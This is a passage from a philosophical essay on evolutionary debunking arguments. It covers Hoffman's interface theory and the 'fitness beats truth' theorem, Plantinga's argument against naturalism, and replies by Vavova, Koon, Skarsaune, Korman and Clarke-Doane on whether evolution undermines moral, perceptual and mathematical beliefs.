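Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, offer a mathematical proof. They suppose that the world can be in various states, each with a fitness value, and that each state produces one of *n* sensory states in the animal. Two strategies compete for territories. They share the same senses, and both know how common each state of the world is and how much it is worth. They differ only in how they choose:

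- *Truth* works out which state of the world most probably caused each sensory state, looks up what that state is worth, and chooses accordingly.
- *Fitness-only* takes every state that could have caused the sensory state, averages their values in proportion to their probabilities, and chooses the highest average.

In their example an animal chooses between two sensations, which could be two smells, A and B. There are three foods:

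| Food | How common | Chance of smell A | Chance of smell B | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Middling | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Poor | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Smell A most probably comes from middling food (9 chances in 13) and smell B from poor food (3 in 5). Truth therefore compares 4 with 3 and always chooses A. But the rich food is behind smell A only once in 13 times, and behind smell B once in 5. The averages are:

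- Smell A: (1/13 × 20) + (9/13 × 4) + (3/13 × 3) = 5
- Smell B: (1/5 × 20) + (1/5 × 4) + (3/5 × 3) = 6.6

Fitness-only chooses B and will drive Truth to extinction.

The "fitness beats truth" theorem generalises this. Over all possible fitness functions and probabilities for the states of the world, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of sensory states. This lower bound is one half for five sensory states and 98% for 101.

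The proof starts from the fact that Fitness-only picks the highest average by definition, so Truth can never do better on average and will normally do worse whenever it picks something else. Prakash and colleagues then estimate how often the two strategies choose alike by dividing the *n* ways they can do so by the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways of pairing sensory states. This gives 2/(*n* − 1), which they subtract from 1 to get the bound. If both strategies chose at random, the chance of a match would be only 1/*n*, so on that assumption the bound is cautious.

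But the two choices are unrelated only if fitness varies arbitrarily from one state of the world to the next, as Prakash and colleagues allow. If pools that differ slightly in saltiness usually offer an animal about the same fitness, and its senses are reasonably precise, then fitness in the most probable state will be a good guide to average fitness, and the two strategies will usually agree.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem compares two ways of using the same sensory evidence, not accurate senses with inaccurate ones. Fitness-only uses everything the smell indicates about the food, including the one chance in five that it is rich, while Truth keeps only the most likely possibility. An animal that uses Fitness-only is therefore relying on more information about the world. The theorem gives good reason not to act on a single best guess when the stakes are uneven, but it does not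 show that inaccurate senses are favored. The case for that depends on the simulations, in which different perceptual systems do compete.

### One pair of eyes for many tasks

In those simulations each agent had only one kind of task. Berke and colleagues point out that their frog also has to eat, and that the most nutritious fly larvae might live in fresh water. If so, a frog that cannot tell fresh pools from very salty ones will lay its eggs successfully but go hungry. It could avoid this if its sensations changed with its goals, but human perception does not seem to work that way. A stick looks much the same whether we want to burn it or fight with it, and two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after we have measured them. Berke and colleagues' argument depends on this independence from goals, and they acknowledge that psychologists dispute how far it extends.

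Berke and colleagues tested the idea with the same kind of program. There were eleven amounts of a resource and two possible sensations, red and green. They counted a perceptual system as accurate if each colour covered an unbroken run of amounts, for example red for amounts 1 to 5 and green for 6 to 11. Each of 1,000 agents made 100 choices per generation, for 1,500 generations. An agent could use its sensations differently for each task but could not change which amounts produced which sensation. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of tasks. With one task, an accurate system was the most common at the end of 8% of the simulations. This rose to 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

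Other critics have reached similar conclusions. Martínez argues in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* that Hoffman's reasoning works only under an extreme condition. Angelucci et al. find in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that partly accurate perceivers win in the long run in a model with a more realistic environment. The psychologist Barton Anderson objected in 2015 that animals have to correct their own condition during their lives. An animal that sensed only that its water level was bad would not know whether to drink or stop drinking.

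Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a general result that shows where each side is right. Suppose an animal has one set of senses for all its tasks. For any two states of the world, *w*₁ and *w*₂, take the difference between their values for each task, square it, and average over the tasks:

σ²(*w*₁, *w*₂) = average of (*f*(*w*₁) − *f*(*w*₂))²

Confusing the two states lowers the animal's payoff if the average squared difference between their payoffs is above zero, and makes no difference if it is zero. If the frog's only task is finding water for its eggs, the average is zero, because very fresh and very salty water are equally useless for them. Suppose instead that half its tasks are hunting for larvae, and that a fresh pool is worth 10 and a salty one 0. The average becomes (½ × 0²) + (½ × 10²) = 50, and selection will favour frogs that can tell the pools apart,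 provided that suitable mutations occur and the frog has enough different sensations. So Hoffman is right about differences that never matter to the animal, but Berke and colleagues are right about those that do.

This answers Hoffman better than it answers Korman. Troglodytes distinguish every arrangement of matter that we do, and differ from us only over which portions of it make up single objects. So no added task will reward us for being right about whether a tree is a single object. Similarly, the sensations of the agents in the simulation come to follow the order of the amounts, but the agents do equally well whether larger amounts look green or red.

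### Does the interface theory undermine itself?

Biologists use their senses to study the evidence for natural selection, including fossils, finches and DNA. If natural selection made the senses hide reality, as interface theory holds, biologists seem to lose their reason for believing in natural selection. *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, published by the Psychonomic Society, objects that the theory contradicts itself and ends in solipsism, the view that a person can know only that their own mind exists.

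Hoffman's group has two lines of defence. First, the published abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* presents the result as conditional on the assumption that perception involves inferring the state of the objective world, and there is nothing wrong with assuming a view in order to refute it. Second, Prakash and colleagues assume only what Daniel Dennett and others call universal Darwinism, the idea that selection acts on anything that copies itself with variations, whatever it is made of. They can therefore use the mathematics of selection without trusting anyone's perception of actual organisms.

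At most, these defences show that we cannot both trust our senses and accept the usual account of how we came to have them. But Hoffman also believes that selection did shape our senses into an interface, and mathematics alone cannot give him the evidence he needs that creatures like us arose by copying and selection. The interface theory also creates a problem for debunkers of morality, because their own argument relies on facts learned through the senses about kinship, cooperation and the habits of lions.

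### Plantinga's argument against naturalism

In an 1881 letter, Darwin admitted to a "horrid doubt" about whether we can trust the convictions of a mind descended from the minds of lower animals. He seems to have been thinking of questions beyond the reach of science. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga has argued since 1993 that the doubt should extend to all beliefs, at least for anyone who accepts both evolution and naturalism. By naturalism he means the view that there is no God or anything like God, which is different from naturalism about moral facts.

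Plantinga asks how probable it is that most of our beliefs are true if naturalism and evolution are both true. He thinks the probability is either low or impossible to estimate, because selection acts on behaviour and many combinations of belief and desire would produce the same behaviour. In his example, a prehistoric man called Paul runs from a tiger. Perhaps Paul would like to be eaten but thinks this tiger is unlikely to eat him, so he runs off to look for one that might. Or perhaps he thinks it is a friendly cat, wants to pet it, and believes the way to pet it is to run away.

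Plantinga also doubts that a naturalist can explain how the content of a belief affects behaviour at all. If a belief is a state of the brain, its physical properties seem to move the body, whatever the belief is about. He concludes that someone who accepts naturalism and evolution has a reason to distrust all her beliefs, including those two. He thinks a theist can avoid this conclusion because God would presumably have wanted humans to be capable of knowledge.

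The main reply is that Paul's strange beliefs would not keep him alive for long. If he thinks that running away is how one pets cats, he will run from kittens too. If he wants to be eaten, he will walk up to the next tiger that looks hungry. He would need a new mistake in each situation to cancel the effect of the others, while true beliefs and ordinary desires would work in all situations. Simulations by Berke and colleagues support the same reasoning about perception. Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober added in 1998 that selection can act only on variants that actually arise, so Plantinga would have to show that such false systems of belief were available and worked as well as true ones. They also argued that a doubt this general would apply to the theist's belief in a God who does not deceive us.

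Evan Fales replied that a brain state represents heat only if heat causes it. If so, the brain states that guide people around tigers cannot have arbitrary content.

These replies work against haphazard errors like Paul's. They work less well against systematic errors, because a troglodyte's belief in trogs fits all its other beliefs and never needs a second mistake to offset it. So the replies support our beliefs about what a tiger will do more strongly than our belief that the tiger's matter makes up a single thing.

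### What is secure and what is exposed

Beliefs about where solid matter is, how it moves and what it will do to us hold up well in these disputes. An animal that often mistook one such situation for another would do worse at many of its tasks. Hoffman would count space itself as part of the interface, but the simulations that favour his view depend on agents with a single task.

Even these beliefs need only be roughly accurate. A 2019 comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports describes Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that is safer because it sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away. The comment also mentions Adrienne Prettyman's work on real inaccuracies in human spatial vision that help us tell things apart. Selection gives us more reason to trust our sense of which of two predators is nearer than our sense of its exact distance.

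Beliefs about how matter divides into objects and kinds, and about which qualities surfaces have, are more exposed to debunking. The Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory* repeats a story about a friend of Ludwig Wittgenstein's who said that people naturally thought the sun went round the earth because it looks that way. Wittgenstein asked what it would have looked like if it had looked as if the earth was turning. It would have looked the same. Our garden would likewise look no different if its matter really made up trogs.

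Moral beliefs resemble these exposed beliefs in several ways. People can agree about the ordinary facts and disagree about duties, just as we and the troglodytes agree about every movement in the garden and disagree about the objects in it. More varied problems would have improved our ancestors' knowledge of who cheats and what nourishes children. They would also have favoured whatever attitudes worked best across those problems, but that gives us no reason to expect those attitudes to match an independent moral truth. Korman describes how an error theorist could apply the idea of reliable misrepresentation here. On this account, our ancestors' moral reactions distinguished acts that helped them reproduce from acts that did not, but presented the difference as one between right and wrong. This misrepresentation worked better than an accurate picture would have, because it motivated them more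 strongly.

The moral case also looks worse in one respect. Troglodytes behave as we do, so selection would hardly have favoured seeing trees over seeing trogs, except that trees are easier to keep track of. Moralising lions would behave very differently from us, and selection strongly favoured some values over others. The realist has to explain why the values it favoured are also the true ones. But this difference is partly one of degree, since how easy trees are to keep track of has no more to do with whether they exist than fertility has to do with right and wrong.

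How much the comparison helps the realist depends on what we would lose by giving up the belief in trees. Someone who stops believing in trees can still believe in the wood, its weight and the direction it is falling, and will still step aside. Some metaphysicians have given up the belief in trees, and they use similar arguments against common-sense beliefs about objects, although almost all writers on metaethics dismiss such arguments. Someone who stops believing in moral facts can also keep the ordinary facts, such as that her children will starve if she does not feed them, and she can still love them. A realist will say that this leaves out what mattered, that she ought to feed them whether or not she loves them.

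Trees are weaker companions in guilt than fires would have been, because a debunker could more easily give up believing in trees. Few debunkers want to, though, and those who keep believing in trees as firmly as before have to explain why a moral realist isn't entitled to keep believing in duties.

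## May we use moral beliefs to defend moral beliefs, as we use the senses to defend the senses?

Someone asked for evidence that there are trees will eventually point at one. Similarly, if we ask a moral realist why we should trust our moral beliefs after learning how we came by them, she will eventually appeal to a moral belief such as "pain is bad". Most debunkers accept the answer about trees but reject the one about pain. To justify this difference, they need a rule about when people may rely on beliefs that someone has called into question.

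### A strict principle and a lenient one

Vavova distinguishes two principles that debunkers might have in mind. On the strict one, which she calls No Good, you may keep a belief only if you have good reason to think it true. On the lenient one, which she calls Good, you may keep it unless you have good reason to think it mistaken. She compares the strict principle to presuming beliefs guilty and the lenient one to presuming them innocent.

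Either way, the reason has to be independent, meaning that it cannot rest on the belief itself or on others under the same suspicion. Without this requirement, a realist could answer the debunker just by appealing to luck. Ronald Dworkin, for example, asked why we shouldn't count it as luck that the beliefs selection gave us are also true. Vavova agrees with Street that this reply is too easy. A dogmatist could dismiss any evidence against his opinions in the same way, by saying that evidence against a truth must be misleading.

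Given the strict principle, the case against moral beliefs is quick. Selection influenced all of them, so we have to set all of them aside when we look for a reason to trust them, and then we find no such reason. But the same reasoning applies to the belief that there is a cup on the table:

1. You believe in the cup because you see it, so you need an independent reason to trust your eyes. You reach out and feel the cup, but this helps only if you can trust your hands.
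2. You ask a friend what you are holding, or put the cup on a scale. But you have to hear the friend and read the scale.
3. You can test any one sense in this way by trusting the others. But the question is whether you can trust perception at all, so you have to set all the senses aside at once.
4. You now have no friend and no scale. You also have no optics, no anatomy and no theory of evolution, because people learned all of these by observation.
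5. You therefore have no independent reason to think that any perceptual belief is true, and on the strict principle you have to give up every one of them.

Street's explanation of why our ancestors needed accurate beliefs about predators does not defend the senses independently, since biologists learned about predators by using their senses. A sceptic could have demanded an independent defence long before Darwin, and a debunker who accepts that demand can no longer use her own evidence at step 4.

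Vavova thinks one of Street's later arguments relies on the strict principle. Street argues that there are infinitely many coherent systems of values, so it would be a striking coincidence if ours were the right one, and that we have no evidence for ours that doesn't beg the question. Vavova points out that there are also infinitely many coherent systems of belief about everything else. Katzke's *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* quotes a similar point from Derek Parfit. If a despot demanded that we show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is, we would fail, but our failure would be no evidence that the clock was wrong.

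### What the debunker has to assume about morality

The lenient principle lets us keep our perceptual beliefs, since nobody has shown that our senses generally mislead us. But it requires the debunker to produce evidence that our moral beliefs are mistaken. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, asks where that evidence could come from. The fact that selection favours fitness and not truth is insufficient, because it also applies to our beliefs about tigers, which are reliable. The debunker therefore needs a further premise, which Vavova calls Gap, that the true moral beliefs and the adaptive moral beliefs differ.

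Almost everybody accepts Gap. Having as many babies as possible might spread our genes, but we have no duty to do it. Suspicion of people who look different may have been useful to our ancestors, but racial discrimination is wrong. These reasons for accepting Gap are themselves moral beliefs, however, and this gives Vavova a dilemma for the debunker:

- Suppose we may rely on moral beliefs when we assess the argument. Then we may also rely on the beliefs that pain is bad and survival is good, which are just the sort of beliefs that selection would have encouraged. So selection did not lead us entirely astray, and we can use the sound beliefs to correct the others.
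- Suppose we may not rely on any moral belief. Then, for all we know, morality requires exactly what is adaptive. We have no reason to accept Gap, and so no evidence that our moral beliefs are mistaken.

Vavova thinks that if we assume nothing about which moral beliefs are true, we cannot say how likely the adaptive ones are to match them. It would be like being asked how likely two sealed boxes are to contain the same sort of thing when we know nothing about either.

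She concludes that the more of our beliefs a debunking argument calls into question, the less we have left for judging whether it succeeds. Arguments that challenge only a few beliefs can work. For example, experimenters have found that people who read otherwise identical job applications prefer candidates with stereotypically white names. People who learn this have reason to distrust their own rankings of candidates, because they already believe a name has nothing to do with how well someone would do the job.

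A debunker may object that we can distrust a source without knowing anything about its subject. A driver who learns that somebody has cut the wire to the fuel gauge can distrust the gauge without knowing how much fuel is in the tank. Vavova considers a similar case, in which someone who knows nothing about American politics picks the nineteenth president by drawing one of 45 names from a hat, and can tell that his answer is probably wrong. But she thinks he knows more about presidents than he seems to, since he knows that drawing a slip of paper doesn't make anyone president and that no force guides his hand towards the right name. The driver similarly knows what fuel is and how a gauge measures it. If we assumed nothing about morality, we could not say that selection was unconnected with it.

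The debunker might say that if we can't tell whether a gauge is connected to the tank, we shouldn't rely on it either. Vavova would reply that this is the strict principle again, because we have to use our senses to tell whether they are connected to the world. She claims to have shown only that evolution gives us no evidence against our moral beliefs, not that those beliefs are true.

Katzke thinks Street can avoid the dilemma without accepting Gap herself, because realism undermines itself if the realist accepts Gap. But a realist who accepts Gap usually also believes that pain is bad. A fair test of whether the realist's position undermines itself has to include that belief, which the realist can then use to correct her other values. Katzke also suggests that Street could accept Gap as an antirealist, since the dispute concerns only what kind of truth moral truths are. But if both sides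 may assume ordinary moral judgements while they argue about that, the realist may assume that pain is bad.

### Evidence that you are unreliable

Koon accepts that the debunker has to provide evidence against our moral beliefs, but argues that she can do so without assuming anything about morality. He relies on a theory of higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable your own judgement is. According to calibrationism, the best-known theory on the subject, you should give up a belief if the balance of independent evidence suggests that the faculty behind it is unreliable.

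In one of his examples, a colleague tells Alex that she has put a drug in his coffee which makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese. On the way home Alex sees three geese in a field. He reasons that he is really seeing geese, not imagining them, so the drug must not have affected him. This is obviously bad reasoning, even if the drug didn't affect him. Alex has to set aside his experience of geese when he asks whether he can trust it, and the remaining evidence gives him only an even chance of being unaffected.

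This theory doesn't threaten perception in general. We have no independent evidence that our senses are reliable, but we have none that they are unreliable either, and Koon thinks only evidence of unreliability would require us to give up our perceptual beliefs.

To answer Vavova, Koon needs a case in which someone gets such evidence about a subject he knows nothing about. A physicist hands Pete a black box with headphones and says that it detects morphic resonance fields, which Pete has never heard of. The box clicks at irregular intervals. Pete phones the manufacturer and learns that the box is a metronome that the company discarded because it couldn't keep time. Pete should stop believing that the box detects morphic resonance fields, although he has no idea what they are or whether they exist.

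Koon explains this by a rough generalisation from experience. Something designed or selected for one job is usually useless for any other job you might name. The heart pumps blood well, but it can't do arithmetic or keep off the rain. So if our moral sense was selected for promoting cooperation, that is evidence that it doesn't also detect independent moral truths. More specific knowledge can override the generalisation. Bark evolved to protect trees, so we wouldn't expect it to cure a headache, but we know that willow bark contains a compound from which chemists derived aspirin.

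Realists will say they have specific knowledge of this kind. On their view, morality is largely about treating one another well, so a faculty that evolved to make us cooperate could easily be good at detecting moral truths. Koon replies that we believe this about morality only because our moral sense makes it seem so, and that we have to set its outputs aside, just as Alex has to set aside the geese.

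Pete's case supports Koon only if we can be as ignorant of morality as Pete is of morphic resonance fields. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau hold that some moral claims are true by virtue of our moral concepts, so that someone who thought morality might be about hurting each other for no reason would not be thinking about morality at all. If they are right, we cannot set aside everything we believe about morality and still ask whether our moral sense is reliable. A debunker can answer that defining a word does not ensure it applies to anything. The aliens in Koon's earlier example could have a concept of the forbidden that by definition covers the forests they avoid, but this would give them no reason to think anything is forbidden in that sense.

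Koon says that the requirement to leave out the suspect faculty's outputs is the least secure part of his argument. Thomas Kelly, for example, holds that we should weigh all our evidence together, including how things seem to us. On that view, a realist can say that the wrongness of torture is so evident that learning about evolution should reduce her confidence in it only a little. Koon answers that even on Kelly's view, evidence of unreliability will often be strong enough to defeat a belief.

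### Third-factor explanations

Some realists accept that selection never tracked moral truth but argue that our moral beliefs match it anyway. They offer a third-factor explanation, which says that something is connected both to our moral beliefs and to the moral truths. In a similar way, ice cream sales and sunburn cases rise together because sunshine increases both, though neither affects the other.

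David Enoch's third factor is survival, or whatever else selection "aims" at, which he assumes to be at least somewhat good. Selection favoured beliefs that led our ancestors to promote survival, for example by protecting their children. If survival is good, what promotes it tends to be good too, so these beliefs tend to be true. Erik Wielenberg instead assumes that creatures like us have rights. On his account, any creature able to wonder whether it has rights must have the mental capacities that give it rights. Selection gave us those capacities, so if we believe that we have rights, we are correct.

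Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, starts from pleasure and pain. We can set out his account as a chain of premises:

1. Pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, and pain is usually bad for the person who feels it.
2. Selection favoured ancestors who enjoyed what helped them reproduce, such as nutritious food, sex and the welfare of their children, and who found harmful things painful.
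3. People tend to judge that what they enjoy is good and that what causes them pain is bad.
4. So selection led us to value many things that it had also made pleasant for us. (From 2 and 3.)
5. Things that are pleasant for us are usually good for us. (From 1.)
6. So the judgements that selection gave us in this way are usually true. (From 4 and 5.)

Skarsaune takes it to be an independent fact that pleasure is good, and holds that selection only determined what we enjoy. Once our ancestors enjoyed sweet fruit, eating it was good for them, and they were inclined to think so. Street had compared selection to winds and tides that carry a boat wherever they happen to go, but on Skarsaune's account selection influenced both what was good for our ancestors and what they were inclined to think was good.

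The account does not cover all our evolved tendencies. Skarsaune notes that we also tend to return good for good and ill for ill, admire altruism and prefer our own group. He thinks these tendencies have influenced our beliefs less than pleasure and pain have. Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, Nietzsche rejected the admiration for altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject group prejudice. But hardly anyone can help thinking that starving is bad.

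Premise 1 also concerns only what is good or bad for the person who has the feeling. Skarsaune treats the claim that your pain gives me a reason to help you as separate. His account is therefore a better reply to Street, whose dilemma covers reasons of self-interest, than to Joyce, whose argument targets only moral judgements.

### Street on the badness of pain

Street had foreseen that realists would appeal to pain, and argued that its badness depends on our attitudes if a sensation has to bother us in order to be a pain. Skarsaune objects that she runs together four states of mind:

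- disliking a sensation
- feeling moved to stop it
- believing that one has a reason to stop it
- believing that it is bad

Being in pain cannot require either belief, because animals without concepts can suffer. It may require disliking the sensation, or perhaps an urge to make it stop. But realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel never said that pain's badness was independent of that dislike or urge. Nagel thought that people in pain feel an involuntary aversion to it, and he also used pain as a leading example of something objectively bad.

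Skarsaune suggests defining realism about value as the view that evaluative facts are independent of our beliefs and judgements. On this definition, a realist about pain holds that someone in pain who judges that it isn't bad is usually mistaken. This seems a fair description of what most realists believe, and Street's argument about pain does not refute it. But the definition does not answer Street's evolutionary question, since realists must still explain how they know that pain is bad independently of what we believe.

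### Do these explanations beg the question?

Street calls it "trivially question-begging" to defend our moral beliefs by appealing to the goodness of survival or the badness of pain. The debunker has questioned all our evaluative beliefs, and the realist replies by relying on some of them. This is like a patient answering an optometrist's doubts about his colour vision by pointing at a chair and saying that it is blue and looks blue to him.

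Koon agrees. If we set aside our moral intuitions, he says, we have no more reason to connect goodness with survival than with death and misery. His aliens could also construct a third-factor explanation. Staying out of the forests protected their reproductive cells from radiation. If they assume that they have a duty to protect those cells, it follows that they really ought to stay out and that their belief is no accident. This explanation would persuade few readers who doubted that the forests were forbidden.

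Skarsaune tries to avoid the charge by not asserting premise 1. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, he says, his account explains why many of our judgements are true. If not, many or most of our judgements are false anyway, including the beliefs that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin and that we have reason not to torture people. He concludes that realism's implying massive error in that case is no more an objection to it than it is "an objection to a map that it fits the terrain".

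This works against Street's claim that realists must conclude that most of our evaluative judgements are off track. Skarsaune can say that realists have to conclude this only if pain isn't bad. It is less effective against a debunker who only wants to undercut our beliefs. The driver with the cut wire can also say that the reading "full" is correct if the tank is full and wrong if it is empty. That is true, but he still has no reason to think that the tank is full.

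### Bootstrapping

Korman grants that realists who argue like this rely on the beliefs in question, but he denies that this is always a mistake. He calls it bootstrapping, which means using the outputs of a faculty to argue that the faculty is reliable, without independent evidence that it is. He thinks anyone who believes in trees has to bootstrap.

To show why, he imagines a physicist looking for what produced a new particle in an accelerator. One collision would have been enough, but her instruments recorded two at the same moment. She should conclude that both produced the particle, although one would be a simpler explanation, because she has observed them both. Similarly, atoms arranged like a tree would be enough to explain why I seem to see a tree, but I can also see the tree itself, so I have reason to include it in my explanation. However, the physicist has independent evidence that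 her instruments work, whereas I have none that my eyes are right about trees and a troglodyte's are wrong.

Korman adds that Street bootstraps too. She says her antirealism explains why it is no coincidence that breaking a bone is bad and that selection led us to think so. But to know there is a match to explain, she has to know that breaking a bone is bad, and she gives no reason for believing this. Presumably she thinks it obvious, as the realist does.

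Street has a partial answer. If her constructivism is right, I can learn much about whether breaking a bone is bad for me by examining my own attitudes, without any ability to detect independent values. But this check is available only to those who already accept constructivism. While she and the realist argue about which theory is right, both rely on the same obvious judgement.

Korman's main argument for allowing bootstrapping is that a ban on it would leave us with no knowledge. If we could trust a source only after another source had confirmed it, we would need a third to confirm the second, and so on. Either the series never ends, or it returns to a source we have already used, or it stops at one that nothing has confirmed. So we must be entitled to trust some sources without independent evidence. Korman thinks we may then believe what follows from their outputs, including that they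 are reliable. He counts both perception and our moral reactions among these sources.

However, Korman thinks we lose this entitlement if we concede that the facts in question have no explanatory connection with our beliefs about them. Many third-factor theorists concede this when they agree with Street that moral truths played no part in producing our moral beliefs. They then use those beliefs to argue that the match between our beliefs and the truths is no accident. Korman thinks that by then they have lost their entitlement to those beliefs.

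He doesn't require every fact to cause the belief about it. I can know that my email is in your inbox because I know that I pressed "send". Similarly, Skarsaune could say we know that eating is good for us because we know that we enjoy it. But he also needs premise 1, that pleasure is usually good, and nothing in his account connects this fact with our believing it.

Clarke-Doane rejects Korman's limit. In his view, if we can use our moral beliefs to show that they were bound to be true, it doesn't matter whether moral facts help to explain them. A realist who accepts the limit has to argue, as the naturalist Nicholas Sturgeon did, that moral facts do help to explain our moral beliefs, and must give a better account of how they do so than the tracking account that Street criticised.

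### What the science of vision adds

Even if we must at some point use perception to defend perception and moral thought to defend moral thought, the two defences may not be equally good. People have used their eyes to find out a great deal about eyes, and what they found could have counted against trusting their eyesight.

We know in some detail how a cup causes the belief that there is a cup. It reflects light, the cornea and lens focus the light on the retina, cells absorb it, and signals pass along the optic nerve to the brain. We can interrupt this process at any point and watch the belief change. The same knowledge explains why sight fails in some conditions, as when colours fade at dusk because the cells that still respond in dim light cannot distinguish them. Third-factor accounts also describe a process, and steps 2 and 3 of Skarsaune's argument are a plausible sketch of one. But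 the goodness of pleasure makes no difference at any point in that process.

Vision science has also made surprising predictions. In the 1660s the French physicist Edme Mariotte, who knew from dissections that the optic nerve enters the eye to one side of its centre, wondered what happens to light that falls there. He fixed one eye on a mark, moved a piece of paper sideways, and found that the paper vanished at a certain position. Everybody has this blind spot in each eye, but people had not noticed it. Third-factor explanations begin with moral beliefs we already hold and conclude that they are reliable. These explanations can imply that some evolved attitudes, such as group prejudice, are mistaken, but the realists who offer them had already rejected group prejudice.

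We can also check the senses against one another, and they could fail these checks. In an imagined test, someone shows you one of ten wooden shapes, and you then try to find its match by touch among a set behind a screen. If what you saw had nothing to do with the real shape, you would have a 1 in 10 chance of finding the match and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it five times in a row. People would pass this test easily, which is strong evidence that sight and touch respond to the same thing. When the senses disagree, as they do about a straight stick that looks bent in water, we can often work out which one is wrong and why.

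Third-factor explanations don't give moral beliefs the same support. Enoch compares the belief that survival is good, which selection encouraged, with other beliefs that it encouraged because they promoted survival. All these beliefs would fit together whether or not survival was good. The aliens' beliefs about the forests would pass a similar test, so passing it is hardly any evidence that a set of moral beliefs is true.

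Koon uses literacy to illustrate a better check. Selection can't have given us the ability to read, because writing is too recent. But we can confirm that we read correctly by writing a message, asking a friend to read it aloud and checking that the words match. Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, discusses a pill that makes most people's colour vision unreliable. If a trustworthy friend has told you that you are immune, you can go on trusting your eyes, because the pill doesn't affect your memory of what the friend said. Moral thought would need a similar source of reassurance outside itself. Klenk considers whether evolutionary biology could be that source, but doubts it because, as Street argues, our ancestors' moral beliefs would have been useful whether or not they were true.

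The checks between the senses have limits too. Selection shaped sight and touch together, so they may share some errors. Troglodytes would match the wooden shapes as well as we do. The checks still use perception, so they would not satisfy the strict principle.

A realist can also point out that people were right to trust their eyes for thousands of years before anyone understood how eyes work, and ask why she can't trust her moral beliefs in the same way. But checks become important once we have a specific reason for doubt. Alex, who may have taken the drug, can wait a day or two for it to wear off, then ask the farmer whether there were geese in the field. Someone who has learned how selection shaped her moral beliefs can test them only against other moral beliefs.

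## Does the argument also undermine mathematics?

People can check what they see against what they touch, but nobody has seen or touched a number, so we check arithmetic with more arithmetic, much as we check moral beliefs against other moral beliefs. Yet hardly anyone would doubt that 1 + 1 = 2 after reading about evolution, so mathematics may be a better companion in guilt for the moral realist than perception.

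Clarke-Doane quotes a footnote in which Joyce accepts that if his argument also undermined arithmetic, this would be a reductio ad absurdum, showing that the argument contains a mistake. But he thinks arithmetic is not undermined. Even if the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 is innate, he says, "we have no grasp of how this belief might have enhanced reproductive fitness" unless we assume that it is true. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong similarly holds that people who believed that 2 + 3 = 4 would not have survived, because 2 + 3 = 5. On this view, beliefs about numbers, like beliefs about fires and predators, helped people survive because they were true.

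### One lion to the left and one to the right

Clarke-Doane tests Joyce's claim with an example. Two creatures are hiding behind bushes, with one lion to their left and another to their right. One creature believes that 1 + 1 = 2 and stays put. The other believes that 1 + 1 = 0, concludes that there are no lions, walks out and gets eaten. It seems we have to assume that 1 + 1 really is 2 to explain why the first creature did better.

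Clarke-Doane thinks we only need facts about lions. The sentence "1 + 1 = 2" is about numbers, and it says that addition takes 1 and 1 to 2. In "there are two lions", the word "two" does a different job. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* explains the difference with an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. In "the number of Jupiter's moons is four", the word "four" seems to name an object. In "Jupiter has four moons" it works as an adjective, and we can replace it with "there is", "any" and "the same as". We can do this with the lions too:

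1. There is a lion to the left, which we can call *a*, and any lion to the left is the same as *a*.
2. There is a lion to the right, which we can call *b*, and any lion to the right is the same as *b*.
3. No lion is both to the left and to the right, so *a* and *b* are different lions.
4. Any lion to the left or the right is either *a* or *b*. (From 1 and 2.)
5. So there is a lion, and a different lion, and no others. (From 3 and 4.)

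Line 5 is what we mean by "there are exactly two lions". If L*x* means that *x* is a lion to the left and R*x* that *x* is a lion to the right, logicians write it as ∃*x*∃*y*(*x* ≠ *y* ∧ (L*x* ∨ R*x*) ∧ (L*y* ∨ R*y*) ∧ ∀*z*((L*z* ∨ R*z*) → (*z* = *x* ∨ *z* = *y*))). Line 5 follows by logic alone, and it refers to lions but not to numbers. Even if numbers did not exist, there would still be two lions and the second creature would still be eaten.

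The adaptive link account seems to work for arithmetic. Believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors because it led them to expect a second lion, whether or not the belief was true of any numbers. The belief that one ought to feed one's young helped in the same way.

Someone might reply that arithmetic is about physical things such as the lions. Franklin (2021), in *‘Let no-one ignorant of geometry…’*, describes a view he calls Aristotelian, on which mathematics studies properties of physical things, such as symmetry and ratio. His example is the seven bridges of Königsberg. Nobody could walk across all of them without crossing one twice, and Leonhard Euler proved why. Walking into a piece of land and out again uses two bridges, but each piece of land had an odd number of them. Franklin says that the proof applies to the bridges themselves. If he is right, two lions in the grass are a case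 of 1 + 1 = 2, and we can't explain the creature's escape without arithmetic.

Moral naturalists make the same move, but they then face Street's question about which natural facts are the moral ones. The Aristotelian can answer the corresponding question about mathematics more easily, since people with very different attitudes would agree about when there are two lions. But this view fits small collections of animals much better than it fits infinite sets, and Franklin allows that there may be no very large sets or that we know nothing about them.

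### Is logic about lions general enough?

Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong raised another objection in 2012. Step 5 explains why one creature survived one afternoon. But believing that 1 + 1 = 2 must also have helped with cliffs, fruit and rivals, and we want to explain why it helped in general. A truth about lions can't explain that, whereas the truth that 1 + 1 = 2 seems to explain every case.

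Clarke-Doane suggests three ways of answering. One uses second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties. We can then say that for any properties F, G and H, if exactly one F is G, exactly one F is H and no G is H, then exactly two Fs are G or H. This covers lions, cliffs and everything else. But philosophers often find our knowledge of second-order logic as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic, so this answer may leave the debunker with a similar puzzle.

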